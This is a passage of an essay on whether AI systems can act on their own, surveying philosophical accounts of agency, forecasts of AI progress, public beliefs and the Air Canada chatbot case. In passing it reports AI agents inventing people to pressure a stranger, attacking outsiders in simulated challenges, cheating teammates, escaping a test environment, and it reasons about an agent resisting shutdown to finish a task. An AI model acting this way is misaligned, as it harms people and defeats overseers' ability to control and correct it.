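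Dung responds to the objection that usefulness to an observer is not a fact about the machine by arguing that the pattern in the behaviour is real, even though people find it by looking for goals. A critic can still object that this standard is too easy to meet, since even a thermostat brings the house back to 20 degrees whenever somebody opens a window. But the critic can't use the intentional stance selectively, and saying that ChatGPT is only *trying* to guess the next word already attributes a goal to it. Dung points out that attributing the goal of accurate text prediction is the best way to predict the behaviour of a large pretrained model.

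### Learning what an action leads to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) holds that a system is not an agent just because it is useful to describe it as one. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action when a system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state that indicates something about the world. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs and doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later.

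Reinforcement learning can do this. In one common method, called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. After acting, it corrects the estimate by

R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken),

where R is the reward it has just received and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose that going left in a game earns 1 point and ends the game. Going right earns nothing, but leads to a room with a lever that earns 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system applies each correction in full. The first time it goes right, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so it learns nothing. Then it pulls the lever, and the estimate for the lever rises to 10. The next time it goes right, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Right is now worth 9 and left at most 1, so the system goes right for the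 sake of the lever.

AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because the label it gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Neither can a language model in pretraining, because its guesses don't change the text. Butlin concludes that a model with only pretraining is not an agent, even when software feeds its output back to it, because it never learned to choose words based on what they would lead to. Of these accounts, Butlin's gives the pattern-matching argument the strongest support. By this standard, the PaLM model that did household chores in *ReAct* probably wasn't an agent.

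The case is different for current models that developers train inside agent loops, where each tool call changes the model's next input and the reward may come only after many calls. The parameters stay fixed once the model is in use, but Butlin holds that a system that has stopped learning is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

Butlin's emphasis on history has a strange consequence. If engineers trained a second network merely to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, only the original would be an agent. Even more oddly, he accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. It is hard to believe that when two systems delete the same file in response to the same error message, only one of them acts. But Butlin has a serious reason for looking at history. A heart has the function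 of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped it, so a heart that stops has failed at something. In his view, learning from reward similarly creates a standard by which a system's outputs can succeed or fail, and that is what it takes to have a goal.

Dung builds Butlin's condition into a broader account with five dimensions. A system can score high on one and low on another, so there need be no single answer to whether it is an agent. His own examples of chatbots without tools do badly on autonomy and efficacy. Applied to a present-day coding agent, the dimensions give roughly this profile:

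| Dimension | What it takes | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Heading for certain states despite disturbances | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Usually waits for a request, then continues by itself |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Yes, through its tools |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to what a step makes possible later | Yes, if reinforcement learning taught it this |
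| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on its reasons | Disputed |

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a similar profile of seven capacities, including learning, planning and assigning expected values to actions. They call a sponge larva a modest sort of agent because it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They don't call systems that only recognise digits or predict protein shapes agents.

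The row on intentionality covers the starting point of the traditional philosophy of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view explains actions by the agent's intentions, and intentions by the agent's mental states. Baker's argument that machines lack the first-person perspective needed for intentions belongs to this tradition. It is unclear whether a language model has reasons in this sense. It can write down reasons and revise them, but those may not be what produced its output, as when Claude explained how it did arithmetic.

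An AI system that fails this test might still be an agent. The encyclopedia entry also says that beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of genuine agency. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) warns that philosophers who start from human intentions find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. A definition designed around a judge's verdict is unlikely to help much with cases such as a spider's behavior.

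### Is anything up to it?

Van Lier wants a definition of an agent that includes Jan but not the earthquake, without requiring every agent to be able to do all that Jan can. Borrowing from the philosopher Helen Steward, she proposes that an agent is an entity that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat sooner or later, but when it eats, which route it takes to food and how fast it moves are up to the animal. Its nature, its surroundings and, van Lier adds, its personal history limit its options. Within those limits its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them.

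She leaves open whether language models qualify. A model appears to fit, because its probabilities give it stable patterns and the random draw lets it depart from them. But the random draw is surely not what would make it an agent. Rolling dice to choose a restaurant makes the choice less up to the diner, and a coding agent can work without the random draw. Steward thinks that agency is incompatible with a fully determined world. If she is right, it is hard to see how a program that always gives the same output for the same input could be an agent, but the same would be true of people if physics turned out to be deterministic. Van Lier avoids the problem by requiring only that things appear to be up to the system.

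Her questions about the models of 2023 are more useful. She asks whether a model could choose not to respond, and whether it could settle anything without a prompt. Agents have since done better on both counts than the chatbots she had in mind. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to copy its teammates' cheats, and OpenAI's Dots don't wait for a request each time before they act. A sceptic can reply that training also produced the refusals, and that a user switched on the Dot. Van Lier has a similar doubt about laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot runs them. She leaves open whether they are autonomous or merely automated at a higher level.

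### Having something at stake

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold that an agent is a system that defines its own boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its activity, and regulates that activity by norms.

Philosophers require individuality because something has to determine where a system ends. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because a person groups them for convenience. If every agent needed an observer to set its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary, the membrane.

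The requirement that the agent be the source of its activity rules out things like the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Being the source can't simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it but steers with small movements of its wings. As for norms, Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an organisation that adapts its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Things can therefore go well or badly for the agent itself, not only for its owner.

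Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They find that a model fails the individuality condition because its activity didn't produce it and doesn't even directly affect it, and that it fails the norms condition because it generates no goals of its own. They also find that it partly fails to be the source of its activity, because a prompt starts and steers that activity. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain some control over his life.

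An agent loop changes only part of this. An agent that works for days, reading its own notes, is much more plausibly the source of its actions than a chatbot is. But it is still unclear where such an agent begins and ends. When a company runs fifty copies of a model on one project, the agent could be the shared parameters, a single run or the whole team, and nothing in the system marks its boundary the way a membrane marks a cell's. The agent also does not need to succeed at anything to go on existing.

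Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within rigid boundaries set by the objectives people programmed. That reason is hard to reconcile with the aims Mythos 5 adopted during AISI's exercise, though it may still be true of final goals.

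### Why only living things might act

The strongest defence of the view that AI cannot act comes from biology. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, doesn't write his argument as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Only a system that can set its own goals is an agent.
2. Only a system that continually produces and maintains itself can set its own goals.
3. Algorithms do not produce or maintain themselves. People supply their instructions, their objectives, their data and the computers they run on.
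4. So no algorithm is an agent.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about self-production. A cell's metabolism makes the proteins and fats that form its membrane and the membrane's pumps. These keep the inside of the cell in the narrow state in which proteins fold properly, and the folded proteins run the metabolism. Each part helps to make the others, and if the cycle stops, the cell dies. So the cell has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep going. That goal makes other things good or bad for it, as sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad. An algorithm has nothing comparable at stake, because a person can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance.

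Jaeger grants that a program could simulate self-production. He thinks the simulation would probably leave something out, because in a cell the code builds the machinery that reads it, whereas engineers keep software separate from hardware. He also argues that organisms live in a "large world" of vague and misleading information, where they must first work out what the problem is. An algorithm's world is small, because people have already defined everything in it. METR's finding that models are poor at deciding what is worth measuring somewhat supports this second argument.

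Unlike the argument from failures, this one doesn't weaken as the systems improve. "Agency is not a matter of size or scale," Jaeger writes, and no number of parameters would make a model maintain itself. He agrees with the critics that AI cannot act on its own, but if he is right, whether it only matches patterns is irrelevant. He counts a bacterium swimming towards sugar as an agent, though it follows a simpler rule than any chatbot does. By his standard, a program would not be an agent even if it reasoned flawlessly without matching patterns.

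### Do people choose their own ends?

One reply is that human goals also come from processes that people did not choose. Evolution made people hungry, sociable and fond of their children, and parents, schools and advertisers shaped many of their other goals. If a goal that comes from outside can't be a person's own, few people have any goals of their own.

Jaeger can give a good answer by distinguishing a goal that something caused from a goal that somebody imposed for their own purposes. Evolution has no purposes, so hunger serves the hungry animal and its relatives, whereas a developer rewards a model for passing tests because the developer wants working code. This distinction isn't quite enough, since farmers bred and trained sheepdogs for their own purposes, and a sheepdog is plainly an agent. But Jaeger can say that the dog is an agent because it also eats, rests and looks after itself,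 and would do so if every farmer disappeared. On this view, the origin of a goal matters less than whether the creature maintains itself.

So the reply defeats the simple complaint that an AI system's goals come from outside, but not the premise about self-production. That premise has difficulty explaining why people act against their own survival, as when they go on hunger strike or give their lives for strangers. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice in nature as benefiting relatives, and notes how much effort it takes a person to overcome the instinct to survive. A defender of the premise could add that a creature could come to care about justice only if something already mattered to it.

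Caring about anything may well have arisen that way on Earth, but that doesn't rule out other ways for a system to have a goal. In Butlin's theory, a system can have a goal because of its history of learning from reward, whereas Jaeger bases goals on survival. The goal still wouldn't be the system's own in Jaeger's sense, because people usually choose the reward. But Jaeger needs to argue that only survival can give a system a goal, and facts about cells can't establish that.

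### Can something steer without wanting anything?

The other reply is that a system can cause and steer events without any intrinsic goal. Steering is required because an earthquake also causes events, and it is not an agent. A system steers when it changes course if something gets in the way, so that the result still comes about. A Waymo car that brakes for a cyclist, goes round a delivery van and still reaches the airport steers events in this sense, although it has no desire to get there.

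A defender can answer that the passenger and the engineers are steering, and the car is their tool. Jaeger writes that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent". But lawyers and soldiers also act on behalf of others, and they still act. The defender can rightly reply that a lawyer also has a life of her own and can resign. Still, it is hard to say on whose behalf an AI system acts when it does something the person behind it never wanted, as when Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a stranger.

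Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that self-maintaining systems give rise to a special kind of causation, in which actions replace mere events and norms replace laws. On this view, everything a Waymo car does is an event, however clever it looks. This is a coherent way to use the word "action", and it may mark a real division in nature. But it gives no reason to expect the car to behave differently, for example when it brakes for a cyclist.

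Jaeger concedes much of this. He allows that algorithms can have purposes and a degree of autonomy, which he describes as selecting tasks or objectives without direct human intervention, and he gives self-driving cars as an example. So he accepts that a system can act without human approval, and his argument doesn't show that it can't choose the means. He denies that it has ends of its own, and his case for that is strong.

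### Does agency belong to one system at all?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think that all these accounts look for the wrong thing. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, usually while working out who must answer for what, rather than a property that a person or machine has by itself. In Samoan, for instance, grammar can show whether a speaker regards someone as the doer of a deed. On their view, if some users treat a chatbot as an agent and others treat it as a tool, there is no further fact about which of them is right.

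This makes their account more demanding than Jaeger's in one way, because nothing can be an agent alone, not even a bacterium. But the account is otherwise easy to meet, since a machine could become an agent once enough people held it to account. The tribunal in the Air Canada case declined to hold a chatbot to account. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will promote talk of "agentic" systems because it shifts blame from the company to the software.

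The worry is reasonable, and their account explains disputes about blame well. It explains much less about what the systems do, such as why Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders in simulated challenges and Opus 5.5 never did. Timaite and Castelle could reply that they never denied this difference in behaviour and that "agency" is the wrong name for it, but then we would need another word for it.

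### Agency without consciousness or blame

Most of the accounts above don't require an agent to be conscious or sentient, but much of the resistance to calling AI systems agents comes from the fear that the label implies they are. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, which is arguably enough to make a being's interests matter morally. Dung's five dimensions don't include experience, and he thinks it an open question whether something could score highly on all of them and feel nothing. Jaeger counts even a bacterium as an agent, though it has no thoughts or intentions. Consciousness also doesn't require much ability to act, since a person with locked-in syndrome may be fully conscious but able to move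 only their eyes.

Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences. If the agents have none, that matters for how people should treat them, but it doesn't show that they can't act.

Moral responsibility is a different question from agency. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. He treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and asks separately whether such agents can be responsible. Van Lier illustrates the difference with a cat that scratches a sofa and a twelve-year-old who writes on a wall. Both have done something, but only the child can understand why it was wrong.

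Keeping these apart resolves much of Timaite and Castelle's concern. Just as a cat's owner can't refuse to pay for a sofa the cat damaged, a company can't escape blame by saying that its agent acted.

### What follows if AI has no ends of its own?

Russell and Norvig, Dennett, Floridi and probably Butlin would count a present-day coding agent as an agent, since none of them requires it to have goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros, Jaeger, and Formosa and colleagues exclude it largely because its goals are not its own. The two groups could agree about every step the system took to repair a shop's checkout and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Most of the dispute is therefore about the last of the four senses of acting on its own, which is having its own goals.

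If the stricter philosophers are right, an AI agent has no ambitions for anyone to thwart and no reason of its own to go on existing, so people need not fear that a chatbot secretly wants power. Responsibility for what the agent does also stays more firmly with people, because all its goals come from a user, a designer or the training they arranged.

The agent still won't necessarily do what those people want. Training can give it a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. An agent may also need some things only as a means to completing its task. For example, an agent told to finish a job can't do so if someone switches it off, so staying on can become a step towards finishing.

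Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that a generally intelligent system with aims contrary to ours will operate freely outside the computing environment people set up for it. But OpenAI's models needed neither general intelligence nor an intrinsic goal to get out of their test environment. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they are more careful about the risks, and warn against assuming that these will fade once people stop overestimating the systems.

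The lack of ends may not be permanent either. Chai and Railton observe that people specify most AI goals "for now", and that nothing in the idea of agency requires people to do so. Animals revise their final goals as well as their plans. The more of an agent's responses its makers fix in advance, the less it can adapt when circumstances change, so a developer who wants a more adaptable agent has a reason to let it set some of its own goals. Jaeger would say that such goals still weren't really the agent's, because it isn't alive.

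## Why did practitioners find the argument weak, and why do others still hold it?

One way to judge the argument is by its predictions. If it is strictly a claim about words, it predicts nothing, because an agent could run a shipping company for a year and a critic could still say it had only matched patterns. But critics often mean it as a practical claim. Harper promoted his article as a reason to doubt that AI would soon transform employment, and LeCun's arithmetic implied that agents would break down on long tasks. Someone who took the argument this way in early 2025 would have expected agents to need a person at almost every step and to do badly wherever the training data contained no ready answer.

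### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

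| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
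| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take years |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | None so far |

Most of these forecasters weren't defending the pattern-matching argument, so their misses don't directly refute it. But anyone who expected less than the average forecaster was even further off. Some of the results also have little to do with agents. Task length measures work that agents finish, but revenue shows only that customers are paying, and a system could score highly in maths just by answering questions.

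A system that only recombines what it has learned should do well on maths problems with known answers and badly on problems nobody has solved. Todd thought there might be a larger gap between hard test problems and new insights, and he gave a breakthrough of this kind a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called that forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and the expected gap hadn't appeared. A critic can still describe the new proofs as recombinations of old techniques, but the same is true of most human proofs.

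Harper's forecast about jobs was right, but that doesn't favour his argument over its rivals, because people who thought AI was advancing quickly, including Todd, mostly forecast the same thing.

Todd traces part of his own error to misreading percentages. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After six months it has gained two points, and someone who expects two more every six months would forecast 12% after two and a half years. The score would actually reach 64%. The small early gains look a lot like a ceiling, and someone who already believes that the system only matches patterns has good reason to interpret them that way.

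In March 2026, Cotra raised her guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year to over 100 hours. Part of her evidence was that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, though it did only four of them reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large video game, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She may have overcorrected, since METR's November estimate was much lower, at roughly a working week.

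Cotra and Todd already took agents seriously before they changed their minds about how fast agents were improving. Their revisions are therefore not evidence that sceptics changed their minds.

### Who changed their minds?

The evidence that using agents turns people against the argument is mostly anecdotal. Piper writes in The Argument that, in her experience, how seriously people take AI depends above all on whether their daily work has required, or at least allowed, them to use it. She finds that socialists mostly dismiss AI as hype, except for those with data-analysis jobs. Journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful, she says, while programmers, economists and analysts are mostly impressed because they have seen AI do things they knew were hard.

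Piper's explanation is plausible. Someone who has never fixed a bug can't tell a hard one from an easy one, so a demonstration means little to them. Journalists have the opposite problem, in Piper's view, because they got their jobs by being exceptionally good at writing, and AI still writes worse than the best of them.

But there are other explanations for the same pattern. Agents do best at programming, largely because a computer can check the results, so programmers and journalists may both be judging correctly what they see in their own work. People also keep using tools they find useful and stop using ones that disappoint them, so heavy users would think well of AI even if using it had never changed anyone's mind.

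A tech lead who commented at Astral Codex Ten says the job has become almost unrecognisable in 18 months. The company's senior engineers no longer write code by hand. Some work that used to take about a week now takes a one-hour meeting to specify and two hours of Claude working under a senior engineer's supervision, but everyone spends more time reviewing code. If this is typical of the company, its agents choose how to do a task but need approval to act, unlike a thermostat, which acts without approval but can't choose how.

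Some firm sceptics no longer dispute the point about programming. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, grants that coding tools have made significant strides. He is a professor who doesn't write code, so he relies on reports from people he considers smart, with good values, who find the tools useful, and he sees no point in arguing with them. He calls this an interesting but bounded phenomenon and still thinks the grand AI future is vaporware.

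Karpf also reprints an email from "Hajin", supposedly an AI agent, offering to cut a promotional clip from his podcast for $20. According to the email, the agent had until 26 September to make its first sale to a human. Karpf couldn't tell whether it was a scam and wasn't going to hand over his card details, but he admits the message was so well tailored to him that it might have worked on someone more gullible. He can think such agents are a nuisance and the industry is a bubble while still accepting that the agents send email.

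Other people have used agents for real work and remain unconvinced. One of Piper's readers asked Claude to add a major feature to a program. The reader caught several bugs straight away, but subtler ones took very long to find, and the result was at best no better than doing the work by hand. The reader also asked why there was no flood of new software if agents raised productivity so much. Another reader found Claude Code "shockingly good" but doubted that anyone would give it a credit card to book a trip, and pointed out that Anthropic itself was advertising more than 100 engineering jobs. These comments date from early 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Both readers were also complaining about quality, and the first reader's agent did add the feature, though with bugs.

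Polls measure use better than changes of mind. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed American adults used chatbots for work tasks. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* put the share using any AI for work at 44% that summer, and 31% said their job required it. These figures include people who use a chatbot to edit emails but have never watched an agent correct its own mistake.

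### Why the description still sounds right

The argument was still in print in October 2026. *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (spiked, 2026) opens with the claim that even the most advanced models cannot think, reason or hallucinate as humans do. The qualifier "as humans do" makes the claim hard to dispute, but it also means that little follows from it.

Piper calls Harper's version of the argument "highbrow misinformation," a term Joseph Heath coined for claims about climate change that are rarely false as worded but mislead well-informed readers. The statement that AI predicts the next word is reassuring, sounds technical and contains some truth, and respected people endorse it. But readers wrongly infer from it that a system built this way can't do much.

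The pattern-matching description may also seem sophisticated because most people believe something less accurate. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% said it guesses the next words from learned patterns, 21% said it follows a script, and 6% said a human writes the reply. A third of respondents thought programmers had written down rules for how the chatbot should write.

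Someone who knows that chatbots guess words knows something that 72% of the respondents got wrong. Mishra sensibly wants more people to know it, since those who think chatbots look answers up in a database are likely to trust made-up ones. But the survey counted word-guessing as the correct answer without going into more detail, so a person could answer correctly and still conclude that chatbots do nothing more than guess.

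Regular users did no better on that question than everybody else. The Rutgers researchers found something similar when they asked people to judge 12 statements about AI. Daily users got 49% right and adults in general got 48%, about the same as guessing, although 82% of the daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. So it is unlikely that people reject the argument because using AI taught them how it works. Piper's programmers have more likely learned what agents can do, which doesn't require knowing how a model works.

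Whether the argument seems right also depends on which system people have in mind. When Pew Research Center asked Americans for the first type of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots, and the next most common answer, robots and science fiction, got 8%. A chatbot waits for a question, writes an answer and stops, so the claim that it can't act on its own is nearly true.

Politicians seem to know little more than the public. Between late 2024 and May 2025, a policy adviser at ControlAI briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. The adviser estimated that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes. ControlAI campaigns for strict regulation on the grounds that AI could cause human extinction, so the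 adviser was trying to persuade the people he or she described, and the account is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

The adviser also encountered the belief that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. Lovelace made the same argument about 180 years earlier, and it is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only ordinary software. The adviser would explain that developers train these systems instead of writing each behaviour into the code. About a third of the lawmakers later supported the campaign publicly. Their earlier views may not have been very firm, or politicians may be easier to persuade in private meetings than people assume.

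### Slogans that outgrew their purpose

Lin calls slogans like "just autocomplete" folk theories, meaning informal explanations that guide how people treat a technology. Experts hold them too. Several, including "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of the web", began as careful points about something narrower. The JPEG phrase was an analogy with file compression. These slogans became folk theories when people started using them as general accounts of what the systems are.

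In Lin's view, the slogans run together things that people should keep apart:

| Things to keep apart | What people conclude when they don't |
|---|---|
| The training goal and the deployed system | It learned to predict words, so the product can do nothing else |
| The probabilities a model has learned and one particular output | It can only produce the average of the internet |
| Information in the model's parameters, in its current context and in outside storage | It remembers everything I tell it, or it remembers nothing |
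| Competence at tasks and agency | It does the task, so it has a mind; or it has no mind, so it can't really do the task |

Two medical trials show how much results depend on the system around a model. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In the follow-up, the doctor and an AI system assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. Lin stresses that the workflow had changed while the model had stayed the same. The description "it only predicts" was equally true of the model in both trials, and nobody could have worked out either result from it.

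A single output can also be a poor guide to what can be done with a model. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of producing a correct proof of some theorem on each attempt. A person who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong proof and may decide that the model can't do mathematics. If a program draws 100 independent proofs and checks each one, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

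Confusion about memory leads people to underestimate agents in particular. An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them the next morning can pick up a job where it left off, even though a critic would be right to say that a deployed model learns nothing permanent from a conversation.

Lin warns just as firmly against the opposite error of taking fluent first-person text as evidence of beliefs, goals or feelings. He thinks people who make this error steer public debate towards questions such as AI rights before there is good reason to, and mistake one striking demonstration for consistent competence. The error may arise partly because people lack better words. CNTI's interview study *Where Information Comes From* reports that people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots produce text and used words such as "thinking" and "reading" instead.

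People can reject the slogan that AI only matches patterns without accepting the most dramatic forecasts. One of Piper's readers shared her frustration with talk of parrots but was equally tired of writers who treat its refutation as proof that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. Understanding AI contrasts the many people at a Berkeley conference who expected human-level AI soon with sceptics who consider AI practically useless, but many positions between these two are possible.

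### What would change a critic's mind?

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro accuses some critics of holding a view that no evidence could count against. They assume from the start that a machine can't have a certain ability, and when a machine does something that would be evidence of that ability in a person, they call it imitation.

Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Her accomplished poems challenged the claim that Africans were intellectually inferior, which people used to justify slavery. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had written the poems herself. Thomas Jefferson later conceded that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but denied that it could produce a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the two arguments, not the wrongs involved.

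In a recent example, six language models rated the credibility of news sources. They agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues, who ran the study, still called the models' success an illusion of knowledge. One could reasonably suspect that the models had read what others think of those outlets, but testing this would require unfamiliar outlets, and calling their success an illusion doesn't help.

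The charge is easiest to see in terms of probability. New evidence should multiply a person's odds on a hypothesis by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a critic gives odds of 9 to 1 against the idea that a system makes decisions. If "real" deciding leaves no trace in what a system does or how it works, every result is equally likely whether or not the system decides, so the ratio is always 1 and no evidence can change the critic's odds.

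Now suppose the critic says in advance that a system which really decides would be five times as likely to finish an unfamiliar week-long task alone as one that only matches patterns. One success shortens the odds that the system really decides from 9 to 1 against to 9 to 5 against. A second, independent success makes them 25 to 9 in favour, a probability of about 74%. Five may be the wrong factor, but other people can dispute it because the critic has stated it.

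Gilestro asks critics to imagine that AI systems keep improving as they have for the past five years, and to say at what point they would concede. A critic who answers well describes a test that somebody could run, holds people and animals to the same standard, and commits to the test before seeing the results. It is equally fair to ask enthusiasts what would change their minds, since some of them blame every failure on a bad prompt.

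His test suits factual claims better than definitions. Someone who says that bachelors are unmarried doesn't need to name an experiment that would change their mind. But critics who treat "AI can't act" as true by definition have to give up the practical conclusions they wanted to draw about jobs and safety. Jaeger's theory looks like a matter of definition, but it does surprisingly well on the test. He holds that only self-maintaining systems are agents, and he applies the same standard to bacteria. An artificial system that built and repaired its own parts would presumably count against his view that machines aren't agents.

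Gilestro himself says a strong sceptic could accept the experimental results, drop the claim of mere mimicry and name something specific that the systems lack. It might be a connection between words and the things they refer to, or an ability to recognise and revise norms. For the question of acting, the best candidate is probably that today's agents have no lasting projects. People supply the goal of each run, and after the run ends, the agent doesn't return to that goal unless somebody or something starts it again.

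A sceptic who holds this view can also say what would count against it. For example, an agent left running with no task might take up a project nobody had suggested and keep returning to it for months, even when its developers rewarded it for doing something else. People often do this, but there is no known case of an AI system doing it. This is a good answer, but it concerns whether an AI has goals of its own, so the same sceptic can agree that a coding agent chose how to fix the checkout.

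### An airline disowns its chatbot

Confusion about what a chatbot can do has already cost at least one company money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. Moffatt relied on its incorrect advice about bereavement fares, according to Sookman (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. When he applied for a partial refund, the airline refused. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue to update the chatbot, according to Business Law Today.

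Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took the second argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was still just a part of the airline's website. Low (2024), writing to a mailing list for lawyers, picked out this response as one of the two key passages. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

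The case isn't an important precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* on the same mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many more like it. The chatbot was also in use before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so it may have been much simpler than today's chatbots.

Still, Air Canada seems to have made both of the errors Lin describes. When it put the chatbot on its website, it took too little care over how customers might act on what the chatbot told them. Before the tribunal, it treated the chatbot as responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told a customer, without needing to decide whether the chatbot understood bereavement or fares.

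The sum was small, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake many times. If a million customers used it and one in a thousand lost the same amount, the losses would total about $650,000. The chatbot Moffatt used only produced text, so a person had to read its answer and buy the ticket. A chatbot with a tool for issuing refunds could have made the same mistake and paid out money before anyone read its answer.

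### What to ask someone who says "it only predicts"

Suppose a finance director is about to give an AI agent the password to the company's accounts, and a colleague says there is nothing to worry about because it only predicts. That description applies equally to a model fresh from pretraining, a chatbot and the agent, since all three predict tokens. But only the agent has the password, so only the agent can make a payment mistake such as paying an invoice twice.

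The director should also ask what exactly the colleague thinks the agent can't do. If the colleague means that it can't move money without someone's approval, anyone can check its permissions. If the colleague means that it can't work out what to do when a payment fails, they can make a test payment fail and see what it does. If the colleague means that it has no ambitions of its own, that is probably right, but it could still make a payment twice without having any.

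Finally, before the trial run starts, the colleague should say what result would show they were wrong. A good answer would be that the agent reconciles last March's accounts without help and finds the errors the staff already know about, because they could test that the same afternoon. If the colleague says that no result could show this, the disagreement is about the meaning of "act", and the director needs another basis for deciding who gets the password.
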